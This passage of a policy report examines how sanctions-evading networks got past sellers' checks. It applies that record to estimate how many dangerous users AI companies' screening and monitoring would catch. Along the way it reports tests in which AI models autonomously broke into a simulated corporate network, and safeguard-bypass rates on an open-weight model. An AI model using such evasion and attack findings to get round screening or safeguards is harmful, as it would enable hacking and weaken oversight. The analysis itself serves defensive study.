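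According to FinCEN, Commerce used the reports to open new investigations, strengthen existing ones, stop shipments and add companies to the Entity List. FinCEN doesn't say how many of the 333 reports led to any of these actions.

FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) found about $9 billion in payments during 2024 that may have belonged to Iran's network of front companies and money exchangers. Much of this was probably oil money. About $413 million went to companies that may have been buying technology for Iran, most of them in Oman, Hong Kong and China. These companies received 87% of their money from likely shell companies and spent it almost entirely at electronics and technology firms. An electronics supplier would have seen only an Omani customer that paid its bills, but a bank that handled the payments both to and from that customer could also have seen the shell company in Hong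 Kong that sent the money.

FinCEN looked for recently registered companies with little online presence and large payments for no clear purpose. It also looked for addresses, trading partners and names that resembled those of companies already under sanctions. Matching these details is a form of account linking, and it only works once somebody has found the first company. A new network with no ties to a known one would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary small trader.

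Small purchases are also harder to detect. The Iranian analysis left out every payment below $500,000, and the remaining 2,027 payments averaged about $4.4 million. NuanQin, the Chinese toy company that sent chips to a Russian importer, shipped only $425,900 worth in two years. Banks can report smaller payments, but there are far more of these to look through.

A bank's report also doesn't necessarily stop the payment. Between January and November 2024, a British oil company's subsidiary in Singapore sent nearly $500 million to an Emirati company that the Treasury only later listed as an Iranian front. FinCEN removed from its data the payments it could not connect to Iran, but does not say how many, so its figures don't give a false-positive rate. No single warning sign is conclusive, according to Mondaq's summary of a later FinCEN alert on Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

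### Customs and trade data

Customs records can show who shipped what to whom. Investigators pick out the goods that weapons plants need and look for companies with no obvious reason to trade in them. Investigators found NuanQin this way. All four big American chipmakers found risky buyers when the Commerce Department gave them similar data in 2024. The Institute for Financial Integrity recommends that banks check customers against the Trade Integrity Project, a public source built on this kind of data.

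This work is slow because so many companies are involved. The institute cites a New York Times investigation that found nearly $4 billion of restricted chips had entered Russia since 2022 from more than 6,000 companies. They averaged less than $700,000 each, so removing a typical company would barely reduce the total.

A company that has never shipped anything has no customs record, so this method misses new shell companies until they start trading. The method also depends on accurate paperwork, and Arnold notes that Iranian networks often mislabelled goods sent through third countries. Some goods never appear in trade data because people carry them onto planes.

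### Parts from captured weapons

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40 other people. FBI technicians recovered data from a chip in the drone's navigation system. According to *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint*, by an FBI agent named Neal, the data contained the name of an Iranian company, SADRA, and the version number of its navigation software. Neal adds that the chip had left its supplier in March 2022 and that SADRA's managing director, Mohammad Abedini, had the same software version in one of his online accounts.

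Weapons rarely contain their supplier's name, so investigators usually read the markings on a part, ask the manufacturer who bought it, and then work through the resellers one by one.

A match between shipped parts and parts found in weapons can also be weaker evidence than it sounds. In October 2023, American police arrested Nikolay Goltsev and two others over electronics shipped to Russia from Brooklyn. The Justice Department said at the time that some of the parts had the same make, model and part number as parts in captured Russian weapons. Chips sold to other customers could match in all three respects. RFE/RL (2023), the American-funded broadcaster, reported that officials had cited serial numbers, which would be much stronger evidence. After Goltsev pleaded guilty, the department said that some of the parts he had shipped were in the weapons.

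Tracing parts works only if somebody recovers the weapon, and usually only after someone has used it.

### Sellers, informants and undercover agents

Sellers do catch some suspicious buyers. Analog Devices, for example, blocked $66 million of sales to such buyers. But *U.S. Disrupts Iranian Procurement Scheme Tied to Drone Attacks* (Esau, 2025) reports that the company also supplied Abedini.

In 2014, Abedini asked Analog Devices for sensors for a doctoral thesis in Tehran, and the company refused because of American sanctions. In January 2016, it shipped parts to Abedini, under the same name, at a Swiss university. The invoice even listed SADRA as a recipient.

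In 2019, Abedini co-founded a Swiss company, Illumove, which Neal describes as a front for SADRA. Mahdi Sadeghi, an engineer at Analog Devices, recommended Illumove to colleagues, and in 2021 it won a contract to develop equipment for testing the company's sensors. From May 2022, Analog Devices sent Illumove at least ten shipments of parts. It also shared technical documents at least 14 times while Abedini was apparently in Iran, most recently in April 2024. Many of them described unreleased products. Sadeghi has pleaded not guilty.

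Esau lists several warning signs that Analog Devices seems to have missed:

- Abedini's LinkedIn page mentioned four years of teaching at Sharif University, which the EU had put under sanctions in 2012.
- Illumove's website was only days old when Sadeghi claimed to have worked closely with its team.
- Illumove's proposal claimed experience with almost half of the relevant sensors, although the company was only months old.
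- Screenshots in the proposal showed SADRA's logo.

Some of these signs are much easier to notice after an arrest, but Analog Devices could have found the 2014 refusal beforehand by searching its own records for Abedini's name, if it had kept them. Those records would have helped only Analog Devices, though, and Abedini also bought other manufacturers' parts through American distributors.

An informant can reveal what a seller's records don't show. For example, an informant sent Texas Instruments photographs that gave the company enough information to block one customer. Undercover agents can pose as suppliers and let a buyer explain what it wants and where the goods should go. This can produce strong evidence of intent, but only against buyers who happen to approach an agent.

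Court papers probably understate how often informants help. Neal says the affidavit leaves out facts that weren't needed to justify the charges, and an investigator would particularly want to leave out an informant's name.

### Seized messages and leaked files

With a search warrant, investigators can read what members of a network told each other and find information that no customer would volunteer in a KYC check. Abedini's email and related records provided much of the evidence in the case. One document, apparently a draft agreement, described Illumove as SADRA's sales and branding arm, whose earnings would go to SADRA. Financial records showed that SADRA's sales of its navigation system rose from about $1.3 million in 2021 to $7 million in 2022. About 99% of those sales were to the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force.

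Messages can also show what the suspects knew. In the Brooklyn case, the Justice Department says Goltsev and an associate, Salimdzhon Nasriddinov, discussed a Ukrainian allegation that parts from the same manufacturer were in the bombs hitting Ukraine. That would make it hard for them to claim they thought the chips were for civilian use.

But investigators need a suspect to get a warrant, so this method usually confirms an existing suspicion. They also need an email company that will obey the warrant, and an Iranian one won't. Leaked files can avoid both problems, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether the files are genuine or complete.

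### Inspections

By November 2022, American officials had held one of Goltsev's packages at New York's Kennedy airport. Goltsev wrote to Nasriddinov, "I don't really understand how they figured [it] out." In June 2023, agents with a warrant searched the Brooklyn home of Nikolay Grigorev, whom prosecutors accuse of buying parts for a supplier of Russian drone makers. The agents found more than 11,500 electronic components waiting for export.

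An inspection like this can stop the goods before they reach a weapons plant, which tracing wreckage can't. But inspectors can open only a small share of parcels, and they have to recognise what they find. In January 2016, Abedini emailed officials at Geneva airport to ask about carrying the Analog Devices parts to Tehran. He described them as unrestricted parts for student projects and attached the invoice. The officials said he could take them as hand luggage.

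### Ten cases

The table covers ten networks that appear in court papers, sanctions notices or other official findings. They are not a random sample, because American authorities pursued most of them and the table includes only networks for which enough was published to identify the people or companies involved. The table leaves out North Korea's IT workers, who earn money for weapons programmes but don't buy the parts.

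*Criminal Complaint* (Miris, 2018) accuses Aiden Davidson, also known as Hamed Aliabadi, of conspiring from March 2014 to February 2017 to break the sanctions on Iran. According to FinCEN, the Iranian company Pishtazan Kavosh Gostar Boshra bought engines and other parts for Shahed-136 drones through two front companies in Hong Kong.

| Network | Earliest known sign | Did a seller's check expose it? | Time from first known purchase |
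|---|---|---|---|
| Abedini and SADRA (Iran) | Drone wreckage, January 2024 | No sign of it; one seller refused in 2014 but sold later | 8 years to the wreckage, nearly 9 to charges |
| Davidson (Iran) | Not established | Not established | About 4½ years from first alleged offence to charges |
| Rah Roshd (Iran) | Captured drone, September 2022 | No sign of it | Not established |
| Ali Majd Sepehr's false American companies (Iran) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
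| Pishtazan (Iran) | Not established; sanctions in February 2024 | Not established | Not established |
| Goltsev (Russia) | Package held at airport by November 2022 | No sign of it | About 17 months from the founding of the first company |
| Grigorev (Russia) | Search of home, June 2023 | No sign of it | 20 months from first known payment |
| Postovoy (Russia) | Not established; charges in 2024 | Not established | Not established |
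| Arms flight through Bangkok (North Korea) | Search of plane, December 2009 | No | Not established |
| The tanker MT Koti (North Korea) | Errors in registration papers | No | Not established |

The earliest known sign isn't necessarily what started the investigation. For example, the FBI may have been watching Abedini before the attack on Tower 22, and a judge must have seen earlier evidence to allow the search of Grigorev's home.

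Six of the ten cases have a known early sign, and in all six it came after the network had started operating. No case is known to have begun with a seller's check, but the other four could have, since nobody has established how they came to light. Ali Majd Sepehr's victims lost millions of dollars, so some may well have complained to the authorities.

Public cases also make sellers look worse than they are, because there is usually no prosecution when a distributor refuses an order and the buyer gives up. Texas Instruments cancels thousands of orders a year, and some of those buyers may have been working for a weapons programme. The table shows that networks that get past sellers can last a long time, but it can't show what share of dangerous orders sellers stop.

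Networks that nobody has caught are also missing, which makes the times look shorter than they really are. Only four cases have a usable time, ranging from about 17 months to nearly nine years. These times start and end at different kinds of event, so an average would mean little. The two Russian networks did not last as long as the two Iranian ones, perhaps because American agencies were paying so much attention to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but four cases are far too few to be sure.

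In the four cases that prosecutors have described in some detail (Abedini, Rah Roshd, Goltsev and Grigorev), they used facts from several organisations. The case against Abedini combined a manufacturer's invoices, distributors' orders, travel records, email accounts and the wreckage of a drone. But turning down a customer takes much less evidence than proving a crime. Analog Devices could probably have refused Abedini in 2016 using only its own files. Rah Roshd's suppliers had less evidence, mainly an email address with a misspelled company name.

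### Listing, arrest and return

Once authorities identify a network, they can sanction its members, charge them, or both. The US did both to Rah Roshd and its manager Hossein Akbari on the same day in April 2025. The Treasury had already sanctioned the company's commercial manager, Reza Amidi, according to the Justice Department. Those earlier sanctions did not help suppliers who thought they were dealing with another company.

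An arrest does more damage, but the suspect has to be somewhere the police can reach. Officers arrested Goltsev while he was visiting New York. An investigator quoted in WTTL, a trade publication, said the network made more than 300 shipments. Goltsev was sentenced to 40 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Canadian National Sentenced to 40 Months for Multimillion-Dollar Export Control Scheme*. Two of the men charged with Grigorev were still free when prosecutors announced the case.

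Italy arrested Abedini in December 2024 at America's request. Three days later, Iran arrested the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala. Iran released Sala in January, and Italy released Abedini four days later. The US had by then put Abedini, SADRA and Illumove on its sanctions list. In September 2025 it went to court to seize cryptocurrency linked to Abedini, as Iran Watch's *United States Seeks Civil Forfeiture of Cryptocurrency* describes.

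When the authorities identify a shell company, its owner can quickly open another, and the Institute for Financial Integrity says the new one often has the same owner or address. None of the sources here measures how long this takes after a listing. Three cases show how quickly networks adapted to other kinds of pressure:

| What happened | What the network did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payments from Russia to an American manufacturer stopped | A Central Asian company began paying instead | Within the same month |
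| US officials held Goltsev's package | Nasriddinov set up a second Brooklyn company | About two months |
| The US announced the return of wide sanctions on Iran | Abedini submitted a plan for a Swiss company | About four months |

The reasons for these changes are partly inferred, though the inference is strong in the Brooklyn case. Goltsev wrote in November 2022 that they would need to ship from several companies to avoid attention, and RFE/RL reports that Nasriddinov registered the second company in January 2023 under his wife's name. The Swiss plan took longer to carry out because Illumove did not exist until mid-2019.

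If these times are typical, a network can replace a company in weeks or months, while investigators may need years to find the replacement. AI proxy services have replaced banned accounts within hours.

But replacing a company quickly can expose a network, because American agencies tell banks to be suspicious of a company that appears soon after a related one goes on a list. Nasriddinov also used a relative's name and the same city for the second company, so anyone who already suspected the first could have connected the two fairly easily.

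Listing also does more damage when a few companies handle most of the money. In FinCEN's Iranian data, 166 companies accounted for 95% of the activity. Listing all of them at once would probably cause Iran real trouble for a while, because their replacements would need bank accounts and trading partners.

### What governments tell sellers

Governments mostly give sellers lists of names and general descriptions of suspicious behaviour. The Institute for Financial Integrity counted 15 guidance documents that the Treasury and Commerce Departments issued together in the five years to May 2025, and found none from before that. Judging by their titles, nine are about evading sanctions or export controls, and six are about doing business in Xinjiang, Hong Kong or Burma.

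The guidance can be specific. In May 2025, for example, the Commerce Department warned about customers who order advanced chips to a home address in quantities too large for personal use. But a careful buyer can read the same guidance and avoid this warning sign by renting an office.

Names are more useful, and the government often has names that sellers don't. For example, suppliers that relied on the Entity List had no warning about Megaspeed until 17 months after American agents inspected it.

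Sellers have also lost a public source of names linked to North Korea, because in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that published them. Eleven governments now do similar work outside the UN.

The argument for sharing more is that a seller can refuse a customer at once, search its own records for related customers, and tell the government what it finds, while a prosecution takes years.

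Investigators have good reasons to keep quiet, one of which is that a warning to a company can reach a suspect who works there. In the Abedini case, Analog Devices sent Abedini an unreleased technical document on 23 April 2024, almost three months after the attack on Tower 22. Neal doesn't say when the FBI found SADRA's name in the drone. If it already knew by April, a phone call to Analog Devices might have stopped the company from sending the document. But Sadeghi worked there and could have heard about the call. Sadeghi later travelled to Iran and, if warned, might have stayed there instead of returning to the United States in August and being arrested in December.

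Sharing names also puts innocent customers at risk, because a company that officials have named only in private may lose its suppliers without ever finding out why. A company on a public list can see that it is listed and appeal, as Alibaba has promised to do for its subsidiary Apex. Telling more sellers increases both the harm from a mistake and the chance that the buyer learns it has been named.

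Arnold proposes that financial institutions put their transaction records into a common database, with codes in place of customers' identities. Analysts could then find patterns that no single bank could see, such as a shell company in Hong Kong paying several new firms in Oman. This would help most with linking companies to each other. It would not protect a chip distributor until someone turned the code back into a name and told the distributor.

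As a compromise, the Commerce Department already sends private letters to exporters. A letter about a particular buyer can stop a sale while revealing less than the full evidence would. But it works only for the sellers that receive it, and a buyer like Abedini, who used several distributors to buy from several manufacturers, could try a seller that had not received a letter.

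## Estimating how many dangerous users screening would catch

No AI company has published the share of its dangerous customers that it catches, so any estimate has to lean on the record of companies that sold chips, sensors and chemicals. How far that record applies to AI depends on five claims:

1. States that bought weapons parts through hidden buyers would get AI in much the same ways.
2. An AI company knows no more about a new customer than a parts seller does.
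3. The AI company can see how customers use its product afterwards, and can cut them off.
4. Serious harm may take very little use.
5. A user whom one company refuses can get something nearly as good elsewhere.

If hidden buyers use the same methods on AI companies that they used on parts sellers, and the companies know as little about new customers as the sellers did, the companies should catch about as small a share of these buyers at sign-up. They should catch more later because they can watch what customers do, except when a customer can cause harm with so little use that there is hardly anything to watch. Refusing a customer achieves less when the available substitutes are better.

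### The same states and the same methods

Sanctions evaders' methods have clearly carried over to AI. Shell companies, lent identities and resellers all appear in the AI cases of 2025 and 2026. AI hardware moves through third countries much as missile parts do. Trade data mentioned in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, suggest that smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026).

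There is less evidence about the states. Most of the known AI cases involve Chinese companies that wanted to copy a model, or ordinary programmers in places where the developer doesn't sell. North Korea's IT workers are the best-documented overlap between sanctions evasion and AI use. State hackers also use American models. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system on top of Claude Code in autumn 2025. But nobody seems to have documented an Iranian or Russian weapons programme opening an AI account through a trading company in Dubai.

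That gap is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Abedini had been buying sensors for eight years before a drone's wreckage pointed to SADRA. Models good enough to interest a weapons programme have existed for much less time.

A better objection is that states now have easier ways around screening. A stolen API key has no close equivalent in the chip trade, and the two users who unknowingly reached Claude through Moonshot and DeepSeek had hidden nothing. If such routes are common, AI screening will work less well than the record of parts sellers suggests.

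An American AI company can pass a missile designer's questions to the FBI, so a cautious programme might prefer to download a model and run it on its own machines. AI companies would then have fewer dangerous customers, but screening wouldn't catch a larger share of those who remained.

### What a seller knows at sign-up

GAO's invented company needed little more than a name, a mailbox and a cover story to buy sensitive goods. An AI company that opens accounts online may at first know a new user's email address and means of payment, and not much else.

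An AI company that asks for a passport and a live selfie is asking for more than most of GAO's sellers did. GAO's invented staff would probably have failed this check because they had no genuine passports, but the villagers in the Indonesian story would have passed. AI companies could therefore do better than parts sellers against invented people, but no better against real people who lend their names, and only on the accounts they choose to check.

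Operators can screen large chip rentals more closely, because one with a few dozen big tenants can spend days on each, visit their offices and ask where the money comes from. Even so, Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced KYC checks "medium", which means a sophisticated buyer still has ways around them. They based the rating on judgement rather than tests, but it fits the record of the parts trade.

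The claim that AI companies know no more at sign-up is therefore true for most API accounts but too pessimistic for customers who rent hundreds of chips.

### Watching customers after sign-up

A chip distributor can do little besides sell or refuse, but an AI company can keep answering ordinary questions from a customer it has doubts about while withholding dangerous answers. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra by refusing a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk and monitoring more of what those users do. According to its safety overview, OpenAI trained the model itself to apply this stricter boundary. Restricting an account in this way lets the company act on much weaker evidence than it would want before closing the account.

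In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its models' hacking safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show what share of dangerous users would be caught, and real attackers will also try things that OpenAI didn't think to test. But an attacker's failed attempts leave a record, which gives the company more evidence than a distributor has about a buyer who hangs up.

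The advantage mostly disappears on rented chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews software designed to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, though even perfect accuracy wouldn't show what a model was for. It does worse when a customer spreads the training over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

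A developer loses the advantage completely once it publishes a model's weights. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, because anyone can run a private copy. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

Catching misuse by watching accounts also takes time. The hackers who attacked other organisations with a victim's stolen API key kept using it for about three weeks. A company that reviews suspicious accounts weekly will learn about a one-day attack only after it ends.

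### How little use an attack can take

AISI has now measured how much model use one kind of attack needs. It spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's previous test networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for a model to find, and it followed many standard security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

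| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Traders were advertising verified Claude accounts for $50 to $340, so an attacker could spend as much on an account as on the run itself. A spending limit low enough to prevent a $168 run would also block many honest businesses.

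AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows that an attack can take very little use if the model doesn't refuse, but it doesn't show that a customer with the public version could break into a real company for $168.

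The attack could still be detected despite the small bill, because the model spent 15 hours probing a network, building tools and trying them out. A developer would miss the attack if it only looked for unusually heavy users. If it reviewed what its models were doing, it would have plenty to notice, although it would still have to distinguish the attack from honest security testing.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the amount of use needed for a successful attack can fall suddenly. AISI got no successful attacks with that model, but got one with a later model for the price of a cheap flight. In April 2026, a model had only just managed AISI's much easier test, which used a small, weakly defended network.

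Finding a single flaw can also be cheap. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

Other kinds of harm require different amounts of model use. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the worst uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not take exceptionally large amounts of computing power. But a small group seeking a biological weapon would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill that a model can't supply. A missile programme, or a company copying a model through distillation, would need far more use. The claim that harm takes little use is therefore well supported for hacking, plausible for a small group seeking a biological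 weapon, and wrong for distillation.

### What a refused user can use instead

Anyone who is refused a closed model can still download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, so it matters how much worse the open-weight model is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. For each open-weight model, it counts back to the first day when a closed model with at least the same score was publicly available.

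On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and another 29 days had passed since then. The lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, then drops at once. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but a refused customer couldn't have bought those.

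Raschka's scores measure general ability, and open-weight models' lag seems to be longer in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. AISI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in the summer of 2026.

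| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

AISI's range for models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Users can also close part of the gap by letting a weaker model work for longer. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Longer runs cost more, but open-weight models are cheap. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

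However, a lag of a few months can hide a big difference in ability when models improve quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warns that the narrower gap it found can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will soon match the jump that closed models made in April 2026.

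The safeguards on the substitutes are weaker too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI, which doesn't compete with Z.ai, also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of earlier open-weight models.

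Attackers are already using open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. It also reports that Z.ai was restricting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in August. Any screening of those partners lost most of its value when the model's weights became public.

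A user without the hardware to run a large model can go to another seller. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's own API charged half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for a model that one independent tester ranked just behind Opus. Similarly, Ansari points out that someone refused by one chip provider can turn to several others.

So refusing a hacker access to the newest model mostly just delays them. GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two models that broke into Zero Energy, was already out in October 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one of them should be able to do the same by about May 2027. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare, and it is valuable only if they use it. Refusing a determined user achieves very little when open-weight models already have the abilities that user wants.

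### A hundred dangerous users in a million

Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are dangerous. Its check catches 80% of the dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative, and 80% is generous.

The check flags 80 of the 100 dangerous customers. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people. So about 0.8% of the 10,079 flagged customers are dangerous, or roughly one for every 125 harmless ones.

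| Change to the example | Dangerous customers flagged | Harmless customers flagged | Dangerous share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| False positives cut to 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| False positives cut to 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 1,000 dangerous customers | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |

Perfect detection hardly improves the list, because almost everyone on it is there by mistake. Cutting the false positives does much more.

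A list like this is a very poor basis for closing accounts but a reasonable one for deciding whom to review more closely. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 10,079 customers would take about 2,500 hours, which a large AI company could easily staff. Suppose the reviewers clear 99% of the harmless customers and keep 90% of the dangerous ones. The shorter list would contain 72 dangerous customers and about 100 harmless ones, so 42% would be dangerous. This only works if the reviewers have new evidence. If they look at the same passport and plausible cover story that the software checked, they will tend to repeat its mistakes.

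OpenAI's stricter refusals are another way to reduce the harm from false positives. If the company applies them to everyone on the list, 9,999 harmless customers lose some answers about hacking that most of them would never have asked for.

The company can also check a smaller group in which dangerous users are less rare. Suppose 10,000 customers ask for advanced hacking help and 50 of the 100 dangerous users are among them. The same check would flag 40 dangerous customers and about 100 harmless ones, so about 29% of those flagged would be dangerous. The other 50 dangerous users would go unchecked.

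The benefit is smaller still if dangerous customers can use a substitute. If half of the 80 dangerous customers in the first example can do the same harm with an open-weight model, the check prevents harm from 40 of the original 100.

### When a refused customer tries again

A network that loses one account can open another. If the company catches each new account with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* accounts gets through is 1 − *pⁿ*. With a catch rate of 90% and 20 attempts, that is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

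| Accounts tried | Company catches 50% | Catches 90% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 39% |

At $50 an account, 20 attempts cost $1,000. To keep a network's chance of getting at least one account through in 20 attempts below 10%, the company would have to catch about 99.5% of the network's accounts. No seller in the record of the parts trade came close to that rate against hidden buyers.

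The attempts are not really independent, partly because networks differ in skill. Suppose half of them are careless and the company catches 99% of their accounts, while the other half are careful and it catches 81%. The average catch rate is still 90%. But over 20 attempts, a careless network has an 18% chance of getting at least one account through and a careful one has a 99% chance, for an average of 58%. In the most extreme case, the company catches every account from nine networks in ten and none from the tenth. The average chance of success then stays at 10%, however many attempts each network makes.

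A network that loses an account may work out why and correct the mistake, which makes its next attempt more likely to succeed. The company also learns if it keeps a blacklist.

### When one account exposes the rest

Linking accounts through stored records helps a company detect large networks. Suppose a company catches 10% of a network's accounts, and half of those catches reveal the whole network, perhaps through a shared payment card. Each account then has a 5% chance of exposing all the others. With 20 accounts, the chance that at least one exposes the network is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. These inputs are illustrative too.

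| Accounts in the network | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

A check that catches one account in ten is therefore quite good against a network of 50 accounts but nearly useless against a single user. This fits what happened in 2026, when developers uncovered several networks with thousands of accounts.

Linking also lowers the chance of success for a network that needs only one working account. If the company catches 90% of new accounts, and half of those catches again expose the network and end its attempts, each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, a 45% chance of exposing the network and a 45% chance of failing without exposing it, so that the network can try again. The network then has an 18% chance (10/55) of getting through before it is exposed, compared with 88% over 20 attempts without linking.

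Accounts' chances of being caught are not independent, which can help either the screener or the network. Twenty accounts opened by one careless person in an afternoon probably share so many details that catching one exposes them all. A better-organised network may keep its accounts in separate groups, so that catching one exposes a group of five and leaves the other fifteen.

Dividing the accounts among AI companies has a similar effect. If the network has five accounts at each of four companies, and the companies share no information, there is still a 64% chance that at least one company uncovers its part of the network. But the chance that all four do is only about 0.3%, so the network will almost always keep some access. One company's discovery would lead to the loss of all 20 accounts only if the companies shared what they found.

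The 64% is the chance that the company finds the network at some point, which may be after the network has finished its work.

Linking accounts helps the company catch more dangerous users, but false links also lead it to penalize more honest customers. For example, an employee who shares an office internet connection with a nominee can lose their account because of the nominee's.

### Estimated detection rates

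The next table gives estimated detection rates for five types of dangerous customer. The numbers are judgements based on the parts trade cases and the AI cases of 2025 and 2026, and nobody has tested them. The true rates could easily lie outside some of the ranges.

The estimates are for a careful seller that wants to exclude all five and has the right to do so. "Sustained use" means about three months of regular use. The figures for rented chips are for a tenant with several hundred, roughly the scale at which the November 2026 rule applies. A tenant with a few dozen would be harder to notice.

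| Customer | API, at sign-up | API, after sustained use | Rented chips, at sign-up | Rented chips, after sustained use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed firm under its own name | 85–95% | 90–99% | 95–99% | 95–99% |
| Openly owned subsidiary | 50–80% | 65–90% | 75–95% | 85–97% |
| State network behind shell companies | 2–10% | 10–40% | 10–30% | 15–40% |
| Person using a lent identity | 1–5% | 5–50% | 30–70% | 35–75% |
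| Customer behind a reseller | 0–2% | 5–25% | 0–5% | 2–15% |

A list search should catch nearly every listed firm that gives its own name. With an API, the search is most likely to miss a firm when an employee signs up with a personal email address and card, which can't happen with a large chip contract.

An openly owned subsidiary, such as Alibaba's Apex, is easy to identify if someone looks up its parent. But an API seller has to check the ownership of a huge number of business customers. Anthropic was still closing ways around its ownership ban about ten months after announcing it, which is the main reason for the low end of the range.

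The estimate for catching shell companies at sign-up is low because no seller's check is known to have exposed any of the ten networks in the case table. It isn't zero because court papers rarely record the buyers whom sellers turned away, and because a chip operator could vet a large tenant about as thoroughly as the nuclear regulators who stopped two of GAO's three invented companies. Sustained use improves the API seller's chances of detection more than the operator's, since only the API seller can read the requests. The top of the API seller's range is still only 40% because most of a weapons programme's questions would look like ordinary engineering.

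An API seller has little chance of catching a nominee at sign-up unless it has seen that person before. The range after sustained use is very wide because detection depends on linking accounts to each other. The low end is for a single quiet account, and the high end is for dozens of accounts with something in common. A private person who wants hundreds of advanced chips is immediately suspicious. A nominee who fronts a company belongs in the row for shell companies.

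The estimates for customers behind a reseller cover screening by the developer or chip operator, which never deals with those customers. A lawful reseller that runs its own checks could do much better. Anthropic did recognise two state-linked users from requests that other companies had relayed, but those users were careless because they didn't know they were using Claude. If a tenant sublets chips, the chip operator can't read the customer's work.

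None of the five rows covers a lone offender who signs up under their own name. Screening at sign-up would catch almost none of these people, and the columns for sustained use are not much use either if the harm takes only a few conversations or a $168 run. To stop such a person, the company depends almost entirely on the model refusing the request, which doesn't require identifying the user.

Suppose that an API seller has 100 dangerous customers, made up of 5 listed firms, 10 open subsidiaries, 25 users behind shell companies, 30 with lent identities and 30 behind resellers. This mix is a guess. Given the low and high ends of each range in the table, the seller would catch 10 to 17 of them at sign-up and 17 to 46 after sustained use. Most of those caught at sign-up would be firms that hadn't tried to hide. Of the 85 customers that had, the seller would catch about 1 to 5 at sign-up and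 6 to 33 after sustained use.

At these rates, screening does worse in the earlier example of a million customers. If the check flags 20 of the 100 dangerous customers and still wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about one in 500 flagged customers is dangerous.
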